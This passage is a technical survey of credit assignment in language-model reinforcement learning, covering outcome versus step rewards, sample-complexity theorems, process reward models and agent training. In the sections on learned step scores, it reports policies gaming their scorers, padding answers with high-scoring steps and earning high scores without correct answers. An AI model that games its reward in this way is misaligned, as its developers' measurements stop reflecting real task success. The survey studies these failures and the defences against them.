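The second and third rows are the fairest test of whether tokens need to be treated separately. They differ mainly in whether a learned network estimates a baseline for each partial answer, and the method without one did at least as well every time. RLOO's large lead over PPO is harder to interpret. RLOO generated four answers per prompt, and PPO's dialogue answers with Llama averaged only 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong.

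The answers in that experiment were short, which keeps the noise from other tokens low. Reasoning answers are much longer, but a learned value function made little difference there either. In tests by Samineni and colleagues, PPO reached 91.8% on grade-school math with Qwen3-8B, while GRPO reached 92.1%. Singh and colleagues tried four methods that estimate credit for separate steps, and none beat plain GRPO given the same training time.

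## How many more trajectories a final verdict costs

A verdict at the end of an attempt gives every action the right credit on average, but it takes more attempts to average out the noise. Most of the theory on how many more are needed is about *offline* learning, in which a developer has a fixed set of recorded attempts, such as a ready-made preference dataset, and can't collect more.

### Coverage of single steps and of whole attempts

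No algorithm can learn much about actions that the recorded attempts don't contain. *Coverage* measures how well the recordings include what a good policy would do. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the recordings, and let $d^{\pi}_t(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is the largest ratio between the two policies:

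$$C(\pi) = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_t(s,a)}$$

A lower coefficient is better. It is 1 if the two policies behave identically and infinite if $\pi$ takes an action that $\mu$ never takes.

Suppose the coin-flipper made the recordings for the toy task, and the target is the perfect policy. If the state is just the step number, the perfect policy does each step well 100% of the time and the coin-flipper 50% of the time, so the coefficient is 2. The same ratio for whole attempts is 8, because the coin-flipper does all three steps well in one attempt out of eight. With 20 steps, the coefficient for single steps is still 2, but the one for whole attempts is 1,048,576.

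Feedback on whole attempts might seem to require coverage of whole attempts, which would make long tasks hopeless.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that coverage of single steps is enough when the label is the total reward. Their method converts totals into estimated step rewards:

1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
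2. On the first half, choose the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals.
3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

The second step is ordinary least squares over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\tau} \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) - R(\tau)\Big)^2$$

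Four attempts at the toy task show how totals can reveal what each step is worth.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | Badly | Badly | 0 |
| Badly | Badly | Well | 1 |
| Well | Badly | Well | 2 |
| Well | Well | Badly | 2 |

The first two attempts differ only at step 3, so doing that step well is worth 1 point. The second and third attempts differ only at step 1, so doing that step well is also worth 1 point. The remaining point in the last total must then come from step 2.

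In a larger task with noisy labels, the fit is only approximate, and errors can go unnoticed because they cancel out. A fitted function might score one action 1 point too high and a later action 1 point too low. If the recorded attempts always contain both actions or neither, their totals are correct, but the total is wrong for a new policy that takes only one of them.

Jia and colleagues show that the Markov property limits this danger. Suppose two equally common histories lead to the same state, and the fitted rewards total 1 point too high over one history and 1 point too low over the other. What happens after that state doesn't depend on which history came before, so later errors can't cancel both. The average squared error of the totals would therefore be at least 1, too large for a good fit.

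At any often-recorded state, the accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same whichever path led there, and later errors must cancel it. A new policy that stays among such states ends with a total error near zero, even if it combines actions in unrecorded ways. It can reach a rarely recorded state at most $C$ times as often as the recording policy did, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. This coefficient therefore enters the bound once, instead of multiplying at every step.

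With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of attempts needed to estimate a policy's return within $\varepsilon$ grows at most as

$$\frac{H^3\, C \log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. In this simple version, $C$ must cover every policy that the algorithm might choose, because the algorithm may favor a policy whose reward the fitted function overestimates. Jia and colleagues also give a pessimistic variant that fits a separate reward model for each policy. It needs coverage only of the best policy.

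They conclude that if step-by-step supervision works better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the totals. This ignores factors that are powers of $H$, which can greatly increase the number of trajectories needed for long tasks.

### What the extra noise costs

Ren and Xie work out those powers in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so returns range from 0 to $H$, and require only that the label be right on average.

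The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the reward and value functions that make the current policy look worst compared with the recorded behavior, while still fitting the totals and each other. It then shifts the policy toward actions with high values under that value function. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $C$ refers to the best policy alone.

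Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general. Their proof uses a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each step. One action earns $(1+\Delta)/2$ on average and the other earns $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The recording policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so the coverage coefficient is 2. The label is like a pass-or-fail verdict that better attempts pass more often: it is $H$ with a probability equal to the return divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise.

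Choosing the worse action at every step costs $H\Delta$, so coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy means detecting a difference of about $\varepsilon/H$ at each step. The number of attempts this takes is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the square of that difference. The same calculation shows what less noisy feedback would cost on this chain:

| Feedback on each attempt | Variance of the noise | Attempts needed (order) |
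|---|---|---|
| Every step's reward, reported as 0 or 1 | 1/4 per step | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The sum of those rewards | $H/4$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One pass-or-fail verdict, worth 0 or $H$ | $H^2/4$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

On this chain, adding up the step rewards increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $H$, and reducing the sum to pass or fail increases it by another factor of $H$. A developer who can't get step labels can still need far fewer trajectories by asking for a graded total instead of a verdict.

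For step rewards on tasks in general, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, which Xie and other researchers proved in 2021. The tasks behind that bound must be harder than the chain, which needs only $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. A learner with step rewards can add them up, so it never needs more attempts than a learner with only totals. In the worst case, then, replacing step rewards with a final label increases the number of attempts needed by at most one factor of $H$. The increase is the full factor if some method needs only order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with step rewards.

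The two papers use different units, so their formulas aren't directly comparable. Dividing every reward by $H$ puts returns between 0 and 1 and also divides $\varepsilon$ by $H$. On that scale, Ren and Xie's $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is lower than the $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ from Jia and colleagues by one factor of $H$. Under Ren and Xie's formula, doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of attempts if the acceptable error is a fixed share of the maximum return, and multiplies it by 16 if the acceptable error is a fixed number of points.

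These formulas describe rates of growth and can't be used to decide how many trajectories to collect. For a task with 100 steps and 640,000 recorded trajectories, Ren and Xie's lower bound guarantees only that the error is at least 0.012 points out of a possible 100, and the real error could be far larger.

### What changes when the label is a comparison

Extending the method to preferences requires changing only how it fits the reward function. Ren and Xie replace the squared error with the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. The bound keeps its $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$, but a new factor multiplies it:

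$$1 + \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\left(e^{\gamma H} + 2 + e^{-\gamma H}\right)$$

The number $\gamma$ is how sharply the judge responds to a difference in return, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the usual formula. The factor comes from the flattest part of the logistic curve, where one attempt is better by the full range of returns and comparisons saturate. With $\gamma = 1$, it is about 45 for returns between 0 and 3, about 44,000 for returns between 0 and 10, and almost a billion for returns between 0 and 20. (A further constant, which affects a smaller term, grows only about as fast as $\gamma H$.)

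Ren and Xie treat this factor as a constant and say the dependence on the horizon is unchanged. That is reasonable if the range of returns stays fixed as trajectories get longer, as when a final answer always scores between 0 and 5. But if each additional step can add a point, the factor grows exponentially with the horizon.

Jia and colleagues' preference bound has a similar term. With returns between 0 and $V$, the number of comparisons includes a factor of $e^{4V}$, which is about 485 million when $V = 5$. Ren and Xie's factor for the same range is about 300. Jia and colleagues consider exponential growth a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model, but the rate depends on the analysis.

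The exponential factor comes from estimating return gaps over the whole range, which some tasks don't require. In the toy task, the learner only needs to learn whether each step should go well or badly, not the size of any gap. Developers can use fewer trajectories by comparing ones of similar quality, since each answer then gives more information about the size of the gap.

### When only a flawless attempt counts

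Totals can reveal step rewards because each step changes the total. This stops being true if an attempt scores 1 when every step is right and 0 otherwise.

Ren and Xie study this rule on a chain of $H$ steps, with one right and one wrong action at each step. If the learner sees a verdict on every step, a single attempt reveals the whole solution. If it sees only the final score, it needs on the order of $2^H$ random attempts. With 20 steps, no algorithm can guarantee an expected score within 1/8 of the best after 262,144 attempts.

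The chance of guessing 20 coin flips correctly is about one in a million. After 262,144 attempts, there is only a 22% chance that at least one has succeeded. The failures give almost no guidance, because an attempt with 19 correct steps receives the same 0 as an attempt with none.

The coverage coefficient for single steps is again 2 here, so good coverage of single steps doesn't help. As with the exactly-two goal, the rule becomes an ordinary sum of rewards if the state also records whether any step has gone wrong so far. But this only moves the difficulty into the coverage. The coverage coefficient becomes $2^H$, because a coin-flipper reaches the last step without a mistake and then gets it right only once in $2^H$ attempts on average.

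Ren and Xie measure how much information about step rewards a scoring rule loses. For each pair of candidate reward functions, they divide the squared difference in step rewards by the squared difference in final scores, then take the largest ratio. Under the all-success rule, two functions can have different correct actions at every step and still give different scores to only two of the $2^H$ possible attempts. The largest ratio is therefore at least $H \cdot 2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million for 20 steps.

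Other scoring rules can lose information too. Suppose an attempt ends as soon as a step earns a negative reward. An attempt with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 then totals 1, the same as an attempt with ten steps that earn 0.1 each. We can't tell from the total that one attempt failed at the third step while the other made steady progress. Ren and Xie prove that, for rules that satisfy certain regularity conditions, a polynomial number of attempts is enough if this ratio and a similar one for value functions stay moderate.

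Proofs and programs resemble the all-success case, because one invalid step makes a proof invalid and one bug can make a whole test suite fail. But they don't match it exactly, since many different proofs may be valid and a programmer can fix an early mistake later.

A pretrained language model also starts from a much better position than a coin-flipper. If each step goes right independently with the same probability, the number of attempts per success is as follows:

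| Chance that a step is right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | About $10^{30}$ |
| 90% | 8 | 37,600 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Coverage leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its answers, and consider a policy that gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions. That policy is 20 times as likely as the original model to give each of them, so the coverage coefficient for whole attempts is 20, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000. This helps explain how pass-or-fail rewards can improve long answers at all. However, pretraining does not keep the coefficient small for problems that the model almost never solves.

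Human comparisons can sometimes distinguish between failed attempts that a pass-or-fail checker would all score 0. Given two failed proofs, a person may prefer the one with a single gap, rewarding partial progress as the Enduro labelers did. Such preferences are easier to learn from because they depend on more than whether every step succeeded, but for the same reason they can favor an attempt that is no closer to a correct solution.

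### A two-step task that totals make exponentially hard

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own attempts. There is no fixed set of recordings whose coverage could be measured, so the paper uses *coverability*, the smallest coverage coefficient that any one distribution of data could achieve for all the candidate policies at once.

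In each round, the optimistic algorithm finds the reward and value functions that predict the highest return while still fitting the data. It tests the resulting policy in $H$ attempts, each of which follows that policy up to a different step and then switches to a fixed reference policy. With returns between 0 and 1, the number of attempts grows as coverability times $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. A version for preferences compares each attempt with one made entirely by the reference policy.

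If every action has only one possible result, as in text generation, a simpler version works. A step's reward is then the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so the learner can fit value functions directly to the totals, without a separate reward model. The bound for this version is higher by a factor of $H$.

These guarantees are useful only if coverability is small. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task that is easy with step rewards and exponentially hard without them. The learner has to find a secret direction in a $d$-dimensional space, and its first action is to pick a direction. The first reward rises as the chosen direction gets closer to the secret one, and the second reward falls by the same amount, except for a small bonus in the first reward for picking the secret direction itself.

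If the learner sees both rewards, each guess shows how close it was, and the number of attempts grows only as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. If it sees only the total, the two rewards cancel, so every wrong guess has the same expected total, 2/3, while the right guess has 7/9. The learner therefore has to test the directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. With $d = 100$, the construction allows more than 600 million directions.

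Coverability is also huge in this task, because each direction leads to a different state, so the example doesn't contradict the general bound. The example shows that an algorithm can depend on a simple pattern in the step rewards that is lost when they are summed. The horizon is only 2, so even short attempts can have this problem.

### Fitting the reward model first can leave a learner stuck

Chen and colleagues choose the reward and value functions together for a reason. The more obvious approach is to fit a reward model to the totals, plan with it, collect new attempts and repeat. They give an example in which this approach never finds the best policy. The learner takes two steps, and only its choice between actions A and B at the second step matters. It considers two possible reward functions:

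| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2 with A | Step 2 with B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner only tries B, it sees totals of 0.39, which both functions fit perfectly. If it settles on the false function, B looks better than A, so it tries B again. Refitting the model after every round doesn't help, because the new attempts give the same total as the old ones, and the learner stays 0.01 below the best return forever. An optimistic learner would consider both functions, try A because the true one predicts a return of 0.40, and find out which function is right.

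The failure occurs only if the fitting procedure always breaks the tie in favor of the false function and the learner never tries A by chance. Language models sample their answers, so they usually keep producing alternatives. The risk increases when training has made a model's answers nearly identical, because comparisons between them can't correct an error about answers the model no longer gives.

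### Assumptions that language-model training violates

Coverage of single steps helps because different histories can lead to the same state. In text generation they never do, and this is the most serious mismatch. In the toy task, if the state also records how the earlier steps went, the coverage coefficient at the last step rises from 2 to 8, the same value as for whole attempts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model writes token by token, coverage of single steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. They expect larger benefits in fields such as robotics, where different movements can lead to the same position.

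Their claim that totals contain nearly as much information as step rewards therefore doesn't carry over directly to language models. The coefficient may overstate the problem, though, because a reward model doesn't treat every text as unrelated to every other. Ren and Xie note that coverage could instead count only the differences that the candidate functions can detect. For instance, a reward model that gave the same score to two partial solutions with the same intermediate result would recover some of the benefit of shared states.

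The theorems also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates and that labels are right on average. If human judges share a bias, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. The theorems for preferences also assume that the Bradley–Terry curve is correct. Ren and Xie's analysis further requires that the value functions under consideration can represent the results of the algorithm's updates for every candidate reward, a condition nobody can verify for a large neural network.

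The algorithms in the proofs search over all candidate reward and value functions at once, which Chen and colleagues describe as computationally inefficient. Developers use algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which follow noisy gradients and have no comparable way to check every candidate that fits the data. These may need many more attempts than the upper bounds on a hard task, or far fewer on an ordinary one, because the bounds cover the worst case.

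## Recovering credit for single steps

Averaging over more attempts is an inefficient way to find out which steps led to a good verdict. A developer who has only final verdicts can instead try to estimate each step's credit directly. Many methods for this rely on the fact that the state in text generation is just the words so far, so a model can return to any point in an answer and continue from there.

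### Restarting from the middle of an answer

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this property to replace PPO's value network. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes $K$ new endings, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. The share of correct endings estimates the value of that point, and the advantage of a step is the change in value across it:

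$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is an ending sampled from $s_t$. After the last step, the actual reward replaces $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. If three of nine endings sampled from the state before a step succeed, and six of nine sampled from the state after it do, every token in the step gets an advantage of +0.33. The policy doesn't train on the extra endings, which serve only to estimate values.

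These estimates are unbiased for any $K$ but noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, the standard deviation is 0.17 for an estimate from nine endings and 0.24 for the difference between two such estimates.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition math, giving every method the same number of attempts per question. VinePPO, with nine endings per step, reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its training rounds took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and up to twice as long with the large one, but it needed far fewer of them. As a result, it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

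The researchers also checked the value network that VinePPO replaces, using 256 endings per step as the ground truth. By the end of training, 65% of the network's predictions were within 0.05 of the truth, compared with 70–90% for the restarts. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five sampled next steps. The 70–90% figure makes the restarts look slightly more accurate than they are. Nine endings can't give an average within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 0.44 and 0.56. The restarts can score 70–90% only because most partial answers are already nearly certain to succeed or fail.

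The speed comparison was with PPO, which has to train a value network. Plain GRPO doesn't have one, and the step-credit methods that Singh and colleagues tried didn't beat it in the same training time. Restarts assign credit to steps well, but the computing time they take could be used for more attempts instead. For this reason, some recent work has gone back to the value network. *TPPO* (2026) aims to train a better one without restarts or extra labels.

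### Training a model to score steps

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of an answer. It learns from step labels, which can come from people or from restarts. Once trained, it can score new answers without restarts.

Because human labels for every step are expensive, Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, labels steps without human annotators. It samples several endings after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models (Zhang, 2026).

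A person judges whether the step itself is correct, while restarts measure whether the model is likely to succeed from there. A wrong step therefore gets a positive label if the model usually corrects it later, and a correct step gets a negative one if it leads into algebra that the model can't finish. Restart labels also depend on the threshold. If one success in eight endings is enough for a positive label, a step from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time still gets one 57% of the time.

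Labels from restarts also depend on the policy that generated the endings. As training changes the policy, its chance of recovering from a given step changes too, so the labels go out of date.

### The change in value is a safe step reward

Training a policy to maximize the sum of its step scores can produce the wrong policy even when the scores are accurate. When the only reward comes at the end, the chance of success after a step is that step's $Q$-value, so a process reward model trained on restarts estimates $Q$. Jia and colleagues prove that using $Q$ as a step reward can change which policy is best, while using the advantage cannot.

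For any reference policy $\mu$ and any other policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The right side is the expected return of $\pi$ minus a constant, so the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest return. When each action has only one possible result, using the advantage as the reward is potential-based shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential.

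The counterexample for $Q$ has two steps. The first action, left or right, earns nothing. After going left, the second action earns 1 or 0, and after going right it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The reference policy goes left and always takes the worse second action, so its return is 0.

| Path | True return | Sum of $Q$-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
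| Left, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The sum of $Q$-values is highest for going right, which loses the policy a third of a point. Going right has a $Q$-value of 1/2 because the reference policy would earn 1/2 from there. The policy then also collects the real reward of the second step, so that step counts twice. Advantages avoid this double counting by subtracting the value the policy already had.

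The remedy for a process reward model of this kind is to reward the change in score from one step to the next instead of summing the scores themselves. Suppose an answer has three steps that each score 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Adding six harmless steps that also score 0.9 raises the total to 8.1, although the answer is no more likely to be correct. If the reward is the change in score, the six extra steps add no reward because the score stays at 0.9.

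The theorem allows any reference policy, but a poor choice can make the step rewards useless. If the reference policy never succeeds from any point before the last step, every earlier advantage is 0 and the whole reward again comes at the end. Errors in the estimated advantages also add up. Jia and colleagues bound the loss in return by $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ plus the loss from imperfect optimization, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the estimates and $C$ is a coverage coefficient. With 10 steps, $C = 2$ and a typical error of 0.01 per step, the first term is 0.28, when returns range from 0 to 1.

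### How policies exploit learned step scores

A policy can learn to exploit errors in a learned scorer. When step scores are summed, the easiest way to do this is to pad an answer with safe steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that replaces the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive 0. For scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the first two steps get 0.2 and the last gets 0, so adding more steps at 0.9 would no longer help.

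Taking the worst score doesn't help if the scorer gives high scores to a style of writing that has little to do with correctness. For example, in *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems. When the only reward was the product of the step scores from a larger process reward model, accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K) ended at 31%, compared with 71% for GRPO with a final answer check.

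Their remedy is to let the final check decide when to use the step scores. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers:

1. If some answers are correct and others wrong, training is ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores.
2. If every answer is wrong, GRPO has nothing to learn from, and the step scores take over.
3. If every answer is correct, the step scores stay off.

In the second case, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, relative to the average total for that prompt.

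| Training signal, 1.5-billion-parameter model | GSM8K (%) | Average of six math benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final check only (GRPO) | 71.1 | 24.8 |
| Final check only (Dr. GRPO) | 71.8 | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 71.0 | 26.7 |
| Totals of later step scores | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| Totals of later step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 72.1 | 27.8 |

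The gate clearly prevents the collapse. The evidence that step scores add much beyond the final check is weaker. VeriGate's headline gains over GRPO, about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About two thirds of the small model's gain comes from a single benchmark, AMC, and Dr. GRPO gets more than half of it without any step scores. Exploitation was also much milder in the larger model, where optimizing the product of step scores lowered the average score by only about one point.

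A second scorer can help reveal when a policy is exploiting the scorer it was trained against. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under its training scorer and 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The final check gave both policies an average reward below 0.02, so the score of 0.51 did not reflect correct answers.

The gate is designed to use the step scores on the hardest prompts, where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness fairly well on a standard set of competition problems but much less well on a harder set, where many correct answers received low scores. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 46% of prompts in one training set and 83% in a harder one, so the step scores can guide a large part of the training.

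The totals also favor long answers. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a ten-step answer gets 5 and the first step of a five-step answer gets 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the totals for a prompt leaves the update unchanged. Their proof doesn't cover raising every step's score by the same amount, which raises the totals most for early steps in long answers.

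This kind of gate needs a final check that can mark every answer as failed. A reward model trained on comparisons gives almost every answer a different score, so the gate would rarely open. The model also has errors that a policy can exploit, so it is a poor safeguard against errors in the step scores.

### Reading step scores out of a model trained on outcomes

DPO's log-ratios suggest a cheaper source of step scores. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of its log-ratios predicts whether a complete answer is correct:

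$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

Each term in the sum then serves as the score of one token, without any step labels. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. The PRIME method uses such scores in reinforcement learning, combining them with the final reward. It keeps updating the scoring model on the policy's latest answers and their final verdicts.

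In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that training constrains only the sum of the step scores, as in DPO. Suppose a correct answer has three steps whose scores add up to 2.2, which gives a predicted chance of success of 90%. Scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 fit the verdict as well as −2, 1 and 3.2 do, but the second set would teach the policy to avoid the first step.

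Their alternative applies the final verdict at every point in the answer. At each token, the average log-ratio so far has to predict whether the answer will turn out correct:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

If each step in the example is one token and $\beta = 1$, the predicted chance of success after the first step is 69% with the first set of scores and 12% with the second. The loss is now lower for the first set. An early step that appears in both correct and incorrect answers gets both labels, so its prediction settles between them. A step's credit comes from the change in the running sum of log-ratios. Gao and colleagues also add a margin that pushes predictions for correct and incorrect answers apart, so the predictions aren't true probabilities.

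ProcessBench measures how well the scores locate the first mistake in a solution, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, the benchmark result rose from 25 for the sum-only method to 39. With 8 billion parameters, it rose from 42 to 46. At the larger size, the two methods were almost equally good at picking the best of several complete answers, at 46.7% and 46.8%. Ranking finished answers well therefore doesn't show that a scorer can score steps.

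Gao and colleagues then used the scores in training. The table gives the average accuracy on five math benchmarks, with eight answers to each problem.

| Training signal (accuracy, %) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only (GRPO) | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| GRPO plus log-ratios from a DPO model | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
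| GRPO plus prefix values | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Bad step scores can be worse than none. The DPO log-ratios lowered accuracy for two of the four models, and adding sum-only scores to GRPO lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy to 13.3%. Prefix values raised every model's accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points. A further version that also adjusts the probabilities of likely tokens the policy didn't choose added 0.1 to 1.4 points.

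The prefix-value model learns to predict the final result from a partial answer, as PPO's value network does, but it represents the prediction differently and is trained differently. The results suggest that the problems with value networks in language models come partly from these two choices, so predicting the outcome from a partial answer may deserve another try.

### Dividing the final score among the tokens

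Another family of methods divides the final score among the steps. Zhang traces the idea to RUDDER, a 2019 method that trains a model to predict the return from a partial attempt and credits each step with the change in the prediction. The credits add up to the return minus the initial prediction. PPO with $\lambda = 0$ assigns the same credit, and RUDDER fails in the same way if its predictor is poor.

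RED, a 2024 method, is especially relevant to preference training because it works with an existing reward model. It fits a linear regression to the model's internal activations to estimate how much each token contributes to the score, which requires no new labels or restarts. Zhang reports that PPO training worked better with RED than with equal credit for every token. But these estimates only reflect the reward model's score, so if the model scores confident phrasing too highly, confident phrases will get too much credit.

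A more principled way to divide a score is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it contains step 1 and at least one of steps 2 and 3. Step 1 then gets 2/3 of the credit, and steps 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. Exact calculation is hard because it requires evaluating every subset of the steps. An answer with 20 steps has more than a million subsets, so methods based on this idea sample only some of them. It also isn't obvious how to score an argument with a missing step.

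Some methods choose which actions to update without estimating each action's contribution. CARL (2025) picks the points where the policy is most uncertain about what to do next. According to Zhang, it performed as well as training on every action, with 72% fewer gradient updates. But uncertainty is a rough guide to which actions matter, because a policy may be uncertain which of two equivalent phrasings to use and confident in a wrong tool call.

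### Tasks with many turns

An *agent* is a model that acts over many turns, for example by searching the web, editing files or running code. Zhang gives typical lengths for several kinds of task:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 1 | 200–800 |
| Hard competition math | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |

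In one software setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt fails because of one bad command on turn 3, GRPO penalizes the other 63 turns as much as turn 3. Zhang also cites an experiment in which agents trained on final results alone began repeating the same safe actions, a failure its discoverers call the "echo trap".

Restarts take a lot of compute at this length. Sampling nine endings from each of 64 turns produces 576 partial attempts. If each runs for half the full length on average, together they use as many tokens as 288 complete attempts, so assigning credit within one attempt takes nearly 40 million tokens. Each restart also needs a copy of the environment as it was at that turn, and resetting a browser or a code sandbox can take from seconds to minutes.

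Methods for agents therefore tend to avoid restarts. AgentPRM trains a model to predict the value of each turn from the predicted value of the next one, as PPO's value network does. Zhang reports that it needed about an eighth as many samples as training on restarts. SWEET-RL gives its scoring model information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer, so it can identify turns that look reasonable but don't help complete the task. Other methods give a language model the finished attempt and prompt it to predict how the attempt would have gone if one turn had been different. This takes little compute, but the prediction is only a guess.

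The evidence for these methods is thin. Zhang checked 42 papers in detail, and only 10 reported results from repeated training runs: 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents. A gain of a point or two from a single run could easily be luck.

### What restoring the state can show and a text log can't

Zhang also gives two propositions about when a step's contribution can be known. According to one, it is enough to restore the state just before a tool call, including files, servers and any other hidden conditions that could affect the result. An experimenter runs the actual call and an alternative from that state, then lets the same policy finish both attempts under the same rules. The average difference in final reward is an unbiased estimate of the call's effect.

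That effect always depends on the alternative it is compared with and on the policy that finishes the attempt. A search query may look valuable compared with doing nothing but worthless compared with a better query. Feeding text back to a model also doesn't always restore the state exactly, because the model's cached computations and random number generator may differ. Zhang suggests repeating identical restarts to see how much the results vary on their own.

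The other proposition is that a text log may not reveal even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden condition, such as which of two servers is running, determines whether an agent calls tool A or tool B. The log shows about as many calls to A as to B, and every attempt succeeds. Two very different situations would produce this log:

| Server running | Tool called | Result in the log | Other tool, situation 1 | Other tool, situation 2 |
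|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | Success | B would succeed | B would fail |
| Second | B | Success | A would fail | A would succeed |

In situation 1, tool B always works and tool A works half the time, so choosing B over A raises the average reward by 1/2. In situation 2, the same choice lowers the average reward by 1/2. More logs of the same kind wouldn't show which situation we are in, because the two differ only in calls that nobody made.

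The example works because the hidden condition influences the choice of tool. As Zhang notes, logs can be enough if the choice doesn't depend on anything hidden that also affects the result, and if both choices actually occur. A model in training usually meets the first requirement because it samples its actions from the text it sees. Two attempts with the same text then have the same chance of each action, regardless of the server's state, and the policy gradient is still correct on average. Logs are riskier when they come from people or other systems that could see something the log leaves out.

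### Comparing conversations after they end

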